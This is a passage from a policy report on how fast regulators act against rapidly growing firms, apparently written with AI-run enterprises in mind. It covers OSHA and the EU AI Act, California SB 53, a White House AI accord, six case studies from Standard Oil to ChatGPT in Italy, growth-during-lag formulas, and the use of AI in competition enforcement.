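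One of the five was a 1983 limit on asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of the stricter limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the estimate too uncertain to prove grave danger over six months, and thought OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing its existing limit. OSHA did not use the power again until the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2021 it ordered large employers to require workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests, and the Supreme Court blocked the order ten weeks later.

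A similar emergency power has worked better in mine safety, a narrower field. GAO found that nobody had challenged any of the five emergency standards the federal mine-safety agency had issued since 1987. But any of these laws would be hard to use against a firm that is merely growing fast. A forecast of 80 deaths from a known poison was too uncertain, so a forecast that a firm will become too powerful to control probably would be too. An agency also needs a statute that lets it regulate the subject. Since US antitrust law allows a firm to grow by selling more, Congress would probably have to pass a new law before any agency could limit growth itself.

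### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes, but its duties start in stages. The first began on 2 February 2025, when bans on a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, took effect.

| Duty | Start | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
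| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Main transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The technology changed during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The slow process at least gave legislators time to respond to a technology they had not expected, and they added such duties before adopting the Act. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used in training, must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that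 these duties already cover much of what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026.

The high-risk duties apply to AI in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines to follow before the duties began. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates, which give companies another 16 months for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software.

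The EU took only eight months to agree on this delay. The same law also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, that ban starts on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the omnibus. The EU can therefore change its AI law fairly quickly when the change is narrow or most of the industry wants it. A limit on how large firms can grow would probably meet neither condition.

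### A state law in California

A US state can pass a law faster than the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers, defined partly by revenue, to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. The governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after Wiener introduced it.

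Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that bill, California took almost 23 months to impose its first duties of this kind, and the law it got was weaker than SB 1047. Most of the duties concern disclosure, so a developer can comply and still grow as fast as it likes.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies. A June 2026 executive order did not compel them to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page AI safety agreement that calls for several layers of control, including outside evaluators and independent board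 oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If they meet the first deadline, the teams and auditors will be in place 93 days after the signing, whereas OSHA's standards took an average of 93 months.

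The accord was quick because nobody had to prove a risk, answer public comments or defend the text in court. Skipping those steps also means that a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, so falsely claiming to have an auditor might have legal consequences, but the government would have to sue each firm separately. The commitments do not cover companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, or AI-run firms founded later.

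The accord could still make later regulation quicker. It mentions future "laws or regulations", and legislators could copy the auditing arrangements if they work. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord could also delay regulation, if politicians decide that the companies have already solved the problem. It does not end the enforcement lag for any of the six, because nothing in it is binding. It also deals with the safety of models rather than the growth of companies. A company may accept an auditor because customers want safe products, but it has little reason to promise to stop growing.

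### Making a rule and applying it

OSHA's seven years and the AI Act's four measure how long it takes to make a rule, not how long every new firm can escape the law. Once the rule exists, officials only have to apply it, which means finding out whether a firm meets the criteria, telling it what to do and dealing with its objections.

Suppose making a rule takes 30 months and applying it to a firm takes six. If the government starts only when the first worrying firm appears, the rule won't bind that firm for 36 months. For any firm that appears after the rule is made, the delay is only six months. Under the merger law of 1976, for example, companies that agree a deal today have to wait for a review, without Congress having to pass a new law. Similarly, a company that trains a powerful enough general-purpose model in 2027 will have duties under the AI Act without any new legislation.

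But the first firm may matter most, because if it takes over its market during the 36 months, there may never be a second. An existing rule would reduce the delay for that firm too, but lawmakers would have to write it before seeing an example of the problem.

Regulators can prepare for unfamiliar problems by writing broad rules. In 2008 about 2,000 shoppers rushed into a Walmart for a holiday sale and trampled a worker to death. OSHA had no standard for crowds, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. OSHA used that duty to cite Walmart in 2009, years sooner than it could have expected to finish a new standard. But broad rules are harder to apply. OSHA has to prove that the industry recognised the hazard, which takes a lot of staff time and may be impossible when the hazard is new. A regulator would have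 the same trouble with a kind of business that had never existed before.

Rules also go out of date. OSHA adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s, and GAO found in 2012 that the vast majority had never changed. The EPA must review certain air-pollution standards at least every eight years. An AI-run enterprise might change its products and methods several times in one year, so the government would soon have to replace a rule that described them too narrowly.

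## How quickly past regulators reacted to fast-growing firms

Most of the times given so far for reviews, lawsuits and rulemaking are counted from an official step, such as a filing or a proposal. A firm may have been growing for years by then. Six cases show more of the delay: Standard Oil, Uber, the e-cigarette maker Juul, Silicon Valley Bank, the Chinese payments company Ant Group, and ChatGPT in Italy.

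For each case we can note when the firm launched or began to grow fast, when officials first reacted, and when the firm first faced a constraint it could neither ignore nor get around. The time before the first reaction is roughly the observational lag described earlier, and the time from that reaction to the constraint is the institutional lag.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. The government later alleged that the company and its allies had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872, and that they controlled 90% of the country's oil business by 1882 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, 1911).

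In 1879 a New York legislative committee exposed the secret discounts that railways gave Standard Oil. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and two years later Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust that held the group together. The owners kept control by other means, and in 1899 they put the companies under a single New Jersey corporation.

The federal government did not sue Standard Oil until November 1906. The evidence filled 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. A lower court ordered a break-up in November 1909, but the order could not take effect until Standard's appeal was over. The Supreme Court upheld it in May 1911 and gave the company more time to comply. *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1911), from the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, set the new period at six months from 21 June, so Standard had until December 1911,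 nearly 42 years after its founding. By then new rivals had cut its share of US refining to roughly two-thirds.

The lower court had also banned the companies from interstate trade until they separated. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, because stopping so much of the country's oil trade, even for a few months, could seriously injure the public. The order also let Standard hand out its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders, so at first the separated companies had the same owners.

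### Uber

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in mid-2010. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates hired cars in the state, while cities license taxis. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposal would let ride-sharing firms operate in California* reports that the CPUC sent Uber a cease-and-desist letter that October, about four months after the launch. The company, then called UberCab, dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

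The CPUC later issued $20,000 citations against Uber and its rivals Lyft and SideCar for operating without authority and other violations. Its staff then settled with all three companies in 2013, according to its final decision (CPUC, 2013). The settlements set safety conditions and let the companies operate while the commission wrote rules for them. It had opened the rulemaking in December 2012 and adopted the rules nine months later, on 19 September 2013, according to its announcement that day (CPUC, 2013). The commission had waited more than two years before starting the rulemaking.

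In the meantime, investors' valuation of Uber rose nearly 60-fold, from about $60 million in February 2011 to about $3.5 billion in August 2013.

The CPUC's rules created a new legal category for companies that use an app to connect passengers with drivers of private cars. They covered matters such as insurance and safety but did not limit Uber's size. Uber welcomed the draft rules in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), saying that its original business, which used professional drivers, could continue "without change". The head of a Los Angeles taxi company was unhappy because the city fixed his prices and Uber could undercut them. Years later, the commission was still deciding Uber's own legal status. One proposed decision would have required Uber to register in two categories and pay three years of back fees.

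### Juul

Juul went on sale in June 2015, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not yet regulate e-cigarettes. A rule that took effect in August 2016 required FDA authorization for e-cigarettes, but the FDA deferred enforcement for products already on the market. Juul's products stayed on sale under this policy, which required a timely application, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025).

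Figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that Juul sold 2.2 million devices in 2016 and 16.2 million in 2017. Its sales therefore doubled about every 4.2 months, almost exactly the rate in the fast scenario for AI-run enterprises. E-cigarette use among US high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, according to the Prevent Cancer Foundation's *In a setback for youth prevention, FDA authorizes Juul*.

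In April 2018, almost three years after Juul launched, the FDA demanded documents from the company about its marketing and its appeal to young people. Under heavy pressure, Juul stopped selling its fruit and mint pods in the United States in late 2019. It could not bring them back because the FDA began enforcing a national policy against these flavours in February 2020.

In June 2022 the FDA rejected Juul's applications and ordered its remaining products off the market. An appeals court paused the order the next day, and the FDA suspended it in July. Juul still came close to filing for bankruptcy, according to Reuters' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025). In July 2025 the FDA authorized the device with tobacco and menthol pods. Juul had once dominated the US market, and its products stayed available throughout the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Juul Gets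 FDA Authorization to Sell E-Cigarettes, Cartridges* (2025).

State lawsuits brought in money, but late. Minnesota took Juul and the tobacco company Altria to trial in 2023 for deceptive marketing and settled for $58 million. The settlement also required Juul to pay more if the FDA authorized its products, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota secures additional $2.5 million payment from JUUL* (2025) reports that FDA authorization triggered that payment.

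### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors examine banks regularly, so they should notice fast growth early. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review. SVB's supervisors could not keep up, even though its assets doubled about every 15 months, which is slower than the middle scenario.

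The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has separate teams to supervise small, regional and large banks. Until 2018, a bank moved to the large-bank team when it reached $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had just over $50 billion at the start of that year, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That July, the Fed raised the threshold to $100 billion to match a new law, so SVB did not move until February 2021. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's own 2023 review says this delayed stricter supervision by at least three years. The hours the Fed scheduled for supervising SVB also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020.

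SVB's new supervisory team had about 20 people instead of eight, but it needed time to get to know the bank. It also inherited good ratings. In November 2021, examiners found serious weaknesses in how SVB managed its cash, but they wondered whether they could reasonably downgrade a bank that the Fed had rated satisfactory in July. They first lowered its ratings in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement committing SVB to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

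Some of the stricter rules had long transition periods. The Fed's first stress test of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which would have checked whether the bank could survive a crisis, was not due until 2024. Other rules applied from July 2022, and SVB broke one of them by repeatedly failing its own tests of whether it had enough cash. Supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter when they should have demanded immediate action.

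On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the day after that. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16 billion.

People still dispute why the Fed was slow. The 2023 review partly blamed the 2018 changes. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* later described that review as rushed and limited in scope, and the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to do another. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Starling did not think the 2018 law had caused the delay.

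The Fed has not released Starling's full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, the Fed official who led the earlier deregulation.

The two reviews mostly explain delays in different years. SVB had already passed the old threshold, so the higher one clearly kept it away from the large-bank team until 2021. The higher threshold does not directly explain why that team then waited so long, and Starling's account of that delay is plausible. But the 2023 review found that supervisors had felt pressure since 2018 to collect more proof before acting, so the same policy change may have made them more cautious.

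### Ant Group

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and in 2015 it launched consumer loans through the app. It funded many of them by bundling them and selling them to investors. Chinese regulators restricted this in December 2017, so Ant began arranging loans that banks funded. By June 2020, consumers owed about 1.7 trillion yuan (around $250 billion) on loans made through Ant, and other institutions carried nearly all the risk.

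Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, they published draft rules under which an online lender would have to provide at least 30% of the money for each joint loan. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing.

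Regulators halted Ant Group's share listing ten days after Jack Ma's speech and five and a half years after the company's first loans. This stopped Ant from raising money but not from lending. Officials then spent more than two years making Ant reorganise its business, and in July 2023 they fined the group 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion).

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

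Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's president had issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and that the other members approved it on 8 April. The president did not explain in the order why it could not wait for them to meet.

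On 11 April the authority set conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* press release. OpenAI told users more about how it used their data and gave them a way to object to that data being used in training, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

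Italy's order against OpenAI took effect immediately, but it applied only in Italy and lasted four weeks. People there could still reach ChatGPT by disguising their location, and ChatGPT kept growing everywhere else.

### The cases side by side

| Firm | Start | First official reaction | First constraint that bound | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1870 | 1879 (9 years) | December 1911 (32 years later) | From Cleveland refiner to about 90% of US oil by 1882 |
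| Uber, in California | Mid-2010 | October 2010 (4 months) | Early 2013 (27 months later) | Valuation up nearly 60-fold from February 2011 to August 2013 |
| Juul | June 2015 | April 2018 (34 months) | February 2020 (22 months later) | Device sales up sevenfold from 2016 to 2017 |
| SVB | End of 2019 | February 2021 (14 months) | March 2023 (25 months later) | Assets tripled by the end of 2021 |
| Ant Group | April 2015 | December 2017 (32 months) | November 2020 (35 months later) | Consumer loans from almost nothing to 1.7 trillion yuan |
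| ChatGPT, in Italy | November 2022 | 30 March 2023 (4 months) | 31 March 2023 (1 day later) | About 100 million users worldwide by January 2023 |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. Uber's early 2013 settlement counts as binding because it set safety conditions, although the full rules came later. SVB's first binding constraint was its closure, because its supervisors had not enforced the stricter standards.

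Regulators took an average of 21 months to first react to Uber, Juul, SVB and Ant, and another 27 months passed before a constraint bound the firms. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, especially for Juul and Ant, but it would hardly have helped with Uber, which California regulators noticed almost immediately.

Famous cases probably overstate how long regulators typically take to act, because people seldom write about start-ups that regulators closed within a few months. But an AI-run firm worth worrying about would already be large, so the famous cases may be a better guide to it than the average firm.

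Hindsight also affects the starting dates, as with Facebook's purchase of Instagram. At the end of 2019, nobody could have known that SVB was about to triple in size.

### Why some regulators were faster

Requiring official approval speeds up enforcement only when the firm has to wait for an answer, as companies do in merger review. Officials can then stop the firm by withholding approval. Ant, for example, could not sell shares while the exchange had doubts. Juul needed FDA authorization from 2016 onward, but it could keep selling while the FDA decided. SVB already had a banking licence, which a bank keeps until someone revokes it.

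Officials can also act more quickly when a business can be stopped at a single point. OpenAI could block a whole country from its own servers, and California closed SVB in a day. But Uber and Juul both operated for years before anyone restrained them, even though Uber ran its service through one app and a single company made Juul's devices. A single point of control makes an order take effect quickly, but does not make officials issue it sooner. The firm may also become too important to shut down, as Standard Oil did. An AI-run enterprise that rents its computers and uses one bank would be easy to stop at first, but much harder once hospitals or factories depended on it.

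Political will is harder to test, since people often infer it from the action it is supposed to explain. The best evidence comes from cases where officials changed course while the law stayed the same. The Sherman Act was 16 years old when Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued Standard Oil. China's securities regulator approved Ant's Shanghai listing, Ma gave his speech, and the exchange suspended the listing, all in less than two weeks. In June 2013 Los Angeles told Uber, Lyft and SideCar to stop operating without permits, but LAist reports that the city's next mayor supported the state's plan to legalise them.

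Willingness to act matters among junior officials too. SVB's examiners had found many of the problems, but feared the consequences of acting wrongly more than those of waiting. According to the Federal Reserve, reviews after the 2008 financial crisis also found that supervisors did not always demand quick fixes for the problems they identified. The Fed's examination teams must now send their leaders a monthly report of any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This could make examiners less comfortable staying silent, though the Fed has also cut its supervision division by about 30%.

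The fourth explanation for a fast reaction is that a clear rule already existed. Italy's authority could use the GDPR, which had applied since 2018. But Standard Oil was 20 years old before Congress passed a federal antitrust law, the FDA had no power over e-cigarettes when Juul launched, and California's rules did not clearly fit a company like Uber. In those three cases, officials needed a new law, or at least a new interpretation, before they could restrain the firm. SVB is the exception, because it broke a clear rule and its supervisors still did not make it comply.

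In the two quickest stops, Ant's listing and ChatGPT in Italy, officials already had the power to act without going to court first, and the firm had to stop while they examined the problem. In the slower cases, officials had to get new powers or build up evidence while the firm carried on. No single explanation accounts for all six cases, and two quick cases are not much evidence, but the pattern fits what we know about merger review and monopoly lawsuits.

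### When fast action was a mistake

If California had enforced its 2010 letter, it would have shut down a service it legalised three years later. Passengers would have lost something they wanted, and other states might have done the same. Delay gave officials time to learn that insurance and other requirements could address the main safety problems. It also gave Uber time to gain customers and investors who would have opposed a ban, so the eventual rules do not prove the first reaction was wrong.

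In 2025, the FDA authorized Juul products that it had tried to ban in 2022. It is not obvious which decision was the mistake. The agency decided that Juul could benefit adults who switched completely from cigarettes, but the Prevent Cancer Foundation fears that young people will start using Juul again. Senator Durbin's office asked in a letter how the FDA could justify menthol pods without the device locks it had considered necessary to keep flavoured products from addicting children.

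A regulator's mistake does less harm when officials can easily undo it. OpenAI lost four weeks of business in one country, which it could easily afford. Juul depended on the US market, and the 2022 ban nearly bankrupted it even though a court paused the order within a day.

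## How much a firm grows while the law acts

Regulators took four years on average to notice and then restrain Uber, Juul, Silicon Valley Bank and Ant. A firm that doubles every *T* months grows during an enforcement lag of *D* months by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*D*/*T*).

The table applies this formula to the three growth scenarios and to four lags from merger review, an interim order and the Google search lawsuit.

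| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (first wait in a US merger review) | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 8 months (interim order against Meta over WhatsApp) | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 46 months (Google search, complaint to liability ruling) | 2,896 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 58 months (Google search, complaint to remedy) | 23,170 | 29 | 5.3 |

If a firm in the middle scenario had yearly revenue of $1 billion when the government sued, it would have about $14 billion when it lost the case and $29 billion when the remedy arrived. A firm in the fast scenario would grow eightfold in the year between the ruling and the remedy.

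The lawsuit rows understate the lag, because the government began investigating Google about 16 months before it filed the complaint. Including those months would multiply the fast firm's growth by another factor of 16. In the merger row, the 1.19 measures only the buyer's growth apart from the purchase, because the purchase has to wait.

### Where the formula breaks down

Over several years, constant growth gives impossible results. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion. There are 19.3 quarters in 58 months, so at that rate its quarterly revenue would reach

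$17 billion × 1.47^19.3 ≈ $29 trillion.

That is about $117 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy.

It is hard to predict how quickly growth will slow. Measured in logarithms, which can be added across quarters, Anthropic's growth fell from ln 2.44 = 0.89 in the second quarter to ln 1.47 = 0.39 in the third, or 43% of its earlier value. If each quarter's growth continued to be 43% of the previous quarter's, all future growth would total 0.29, and revenue would level off at about $23 billion a quarter. The same two growth rates can therefore produce a forecast of $23 billion or $29 trillion, neither of which is believable.

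A more moderate assumption is that the doubling time itself doubles every year. The fast firm then doubles every 4 months in the first year, every 8 months in the second, every 16 in the third, and so on. Over 58 months it doubles

12/4 + 12/8 + 12/16 + 12/32 + 10/64 = 5.8 times.

| Growth over 58 months | Starting at 4 months | Starting at 12 months | Starting at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 23,170 | 29 | 5.3 |
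| Doubling time doubles every year | 55 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Growing 55-fold during a lawsuit would still turn a medium-sized company into one of the largest in the country. But most of that growth comes early, so shortening a long case by a year would do little to limit it. The fast firm would be 47 times its original size after 46 months, compared with 55 times after 58. An order after eight months would bind the firm when it was only four times its original size.

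Growth does not always slow this smoothly. Anthropic's growth, for example, sped up in early 2026 before slowing. The simple formula is reasonable for lags of a few months, but for lags of several years its result is closer to an upper limit.

### How early the process has to start

Suppose lawmakers want to bind a firm before its yearly revenue reaches some size *S*. If the firm has revenue *X* when the process starts, it will have *X* × 2^(*D*/*T*) when the process ends. Setting this equal to *S* gives the latest point at which officials can start:

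*X* = *S* × 2^(−*D*/*T*).

For a limit of $10 billion, the trigger would have to be at these levels of revenue:

| Length of process | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 46 months | $3.5 million | $700 million | $2.6 billion |

Nobody would bring a monopoly case against a firm with revenue of $3.5 million, and a court would almost certainly dismiss one for lack of monopoly power. A monopoly lawsuit therefore can't start early enough to catch the fast firm, even if officials know exactly how it will grow.

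A lower trigger also catches more firms. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used census records of about 5.5 million US firms from 1997. He found that the chance of a firm being at least as large as *s* is

(*s*₀ ÷ *s*)^α,

where *s*₀ is the smallest size and α is very close to 1. It was 1.008 when he measured size by employees and 1.039 when he used revenue. Zipf's law is the case where α is exactly 1, so that a tenth as many firms are ten times as large.

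Under Zipf's law, a trigger set *k* times lower catches *k* times as many firms. Here *k* is 2^(*D*/*T*), the factor by which the firm grows during the lag. Each extra doubling during the lag therefore doubles the number of firms officials have to watch.

Zipf's law is only approximate among the very largest firms. It predicts that three times as many firms will exceed a third of a given size as exceed that size. In Axtell's data, 54 firms had more than about 88,600 employees, and 232 had more than a third of that number, which is over four times as many. The fit is better at smaller sizes, where 2,499 firms had more than about 3,300 employees and 7,408 had more than a third of that. An AI-run enterprise might have no employees, so a regulatory trigger for it would have to use revenue or another measure.

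In a hypothetical country where 100 firms have yearly revenue above $10 billion, a trigger designed for the middle scenario would catch about 160 firms if the process took eight months, and one designed for the fast scenario would catch 400. If the process took 46 months, these numbers would rise to about 1,400 and 290,000. For comparison, US agencies demanded more information about only 41 mergers in fiscal 2025.

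Of the 400 firms, 300 would still be below the limit, and very few of those would be doubling every four months. Restraining all of them would do a lot of harm by mistake, but asking them to report their revenue would not. Officials could narrow the list by looking at recent growth as well as size. This works better for large firms than for small ones, which often double by chance.

Officials also have to guess the doubling time in advance. If they set the trigger at $6.3 billion because they expected a firm's revenue to double every year, but it doubled every four months, the firm would have revenue of $25 billion when the eight-month process ended. If a firm growing that fast reported its revenue only once a year, its revenue could be almost eight times the trigger before officials noticed.

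### When a late order still works

A court order binds a firm however much it has grown, although these calculations treat size as the danger. Standard Oil had been growing for decades when the Supreme Court upheld its break-up, and it still had to obey. A larger firm also has more property for a court to seize and is harder to overlook.

A court can also order an AI-run enterprise's bank and computer supplier to stop serving it, whether or not its agents cooperate. Even if the enterprise grew a thousandfold, a judge could stop it with much the same order if it still used the same bank and data centres. A late order is more likely to fail if the market has tipped, the enterprise has moved its assets, or the government has come to depend on it.

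Tipping is hard to reverse because customers stay with the winner even after it stops breaking the law. The G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* explains that people and businesses may struggle to leave a platform when switching is expensive or when its products don't work well with those of rivals. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, describes digital platform markets as repeatedly ending up with one or two dominant firms. Fideres thinks AI could still turn out differently, partly because of competition from open-source models.

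Suppose a firm starts with a tenth of a market that is not growing, and the market tips when the firm reaches half. The firm must double in size about 2.3 times (log₂ 5) to reach that point, which takes about 9 months in the fast scenario, 28 in the middle one and 56 in the slow one. An order that takes eight months would arrive in time in all three scenarios, but a lawsuit that takes 46 months would do so only in the slow one.

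Half is an arbitrary point, however. Some markets tip earlier, and a firm with 80% of sales may still be easy to replace if its customers can leave in an afternoon. AI agents could make leaving easier, for example by finding better offers and switching suppliers for people. May (2026), in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, suggests that competition authorities might one day use such agents to increase competition, but considers it too early to recommend this.

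Assets can move much faster than markets tip. An enterprise can't quickly move a factory, but it could copy its software to computers abroad within hours and pay its cash out to its owners. It might do this on the day it learned of an investigation, so an eight-month process could be too slow even for a firm that wasn't growing. A court could still pursue owners and customers in its own country, which would matter a great deal if most of the enterprise's income came from there.

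A government that depends on a firm may still be able to stop it but no longer want to. The Supreme Court softened the order against Standard Oil for a similar reason, and a government that relied on an AI-run enterprise to process taxes might hesitate too. The enterprise need not be large, since a small supplier can be just as hard to replace. Keeping a second supplier ready might therefore do more to preserve control than speeding up the courts.

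Even when a late order works, it can't undo all the harm. A court can make a firm pay damages or cancel a contract, but it can't bring back a rival that closed three years earlier or show what that rival would have invented.

### Whether AI could speed up enforcement

Competition authorities already use AI widely. Wolters Kluwer's *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read* reports that all 27 national authorities in the EU, and the Commission's competition department, rely on computational tools. Schrepel (2025), in *Computational Antitrust*, reviewed reports from 25 authorities worldwide and found that all 25 authorities used AI. According to Stanford Computational Antitrust's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026), by September 2026 authorities had moved from using language models for general office work to using them in casework.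 A DOJ official said in a May report, cited in ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division’s reported AI use raises the eDiscovery bar*, that the department also uses AI to detect and investigate violations.

Monitoring could shorten the time before officials first react. Schrepel describes systems in Chile that check the prices of more than 80,000 products and have processed over 360,000 news articles. A monitoring unit in Pakistan has identified 162 potential cases. Software could also make a low trigger more practical, because it could watch 1,400 firms, too many for a small staff.

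Competition authorities most often use computational tools to look for companies that secretly agree on their bids for public contracts. Spotting one firm that is growing unusually fast is a very different task, and Schrepel warns that authorities may come to favour the cases their tools handle best. A tool that tracked growth would need current figures for revenue or computing power, which private firms rarely publish. In *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* by Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026), 30 authorities describe their tools, and lack of access to data limits them more than the technology does.

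Document review offers the clearest time savings. McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?* reports that an AI system tested by Lithuania's competition authority finished an evidence-retrieval task in one week, while similar tasks typically take several months. The overall test results were "mixed, but promising". Luxembourg's authority is developing AI agents that process large sets of documents and look for patterns, and it plans to measure how much time they save. People will still make the legal assessments and decisions, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Collaboration to Accelerate Competition Investigations in Luxembourg* (2026).

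AI can help with drafting too. In April 2026, Stanford Computational Antitrust offered authorities a system that searches their past decisions. An official writing a decision against a dominant firm could use it to see how earlier cases defined the market and which arguments held up on appeal. This might prevent some mistakes that get a case sent back years later.

The Google search case gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Evidence-gathering took 35 of the 46 months between the complaint and the liability ruling. If AI cut that stage by three-quarters, the ruling would come after about 20 months. Before the ruling, a firm would then grow about 30-fold instead of 2,896-fold in the fast scenario, and threefold instead of 14-fold in the middle scenario.

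This estimate is optimistic, because gathering evidence also involves questioning witnesses and arguing about which documents a company must hand over. Even if AI made the whole stage instant, the 11 months from the start of the trial to the ruling would remain, long enough for the fast firm to grow almost sevenfold. A strict judge can also save a lot of time without AI, as the Microsoft case showed.

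Notice periods, hearings and appeals are harder to shorten. Lawmakers might reasonably give an AI-run firm less time to reply than they give a human-run firm, but people would still have to hear the case. As Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, only Congress can increase the number of federal judges, and that number has grown only modestly for decades.

Regulators' use of AI also gives firms something new to challenge. The European Commission used AI to search hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls for signs that tyre makers were coordinating prices, then inspected Michelin and several other companies in January 2024. Michelin challenged the inspection decision in court. Noerr's *Competition Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the EU's General Court implicitly accepted this kind of screening as grounds for an inspection. But the court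 annulled the part of the decision covering an earlier period, because the screening had not produced serious enough evidence for those years. McCann FitzGerald attributes the Commission's success on the main period to officials also having analysed the statements themselves.

ComplexDiscovery expects that US companies may similarly ask how the government trained its system and how often it makes mistakes. Answering those questions could use up some of the time the system saved.

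### More filings from firms

Firms can use AI to give officials more to read. A review takes roughly the amount of material divided by the reading speed, so an authority that reads ten times faster saves no time if the firm submits ten times as much.

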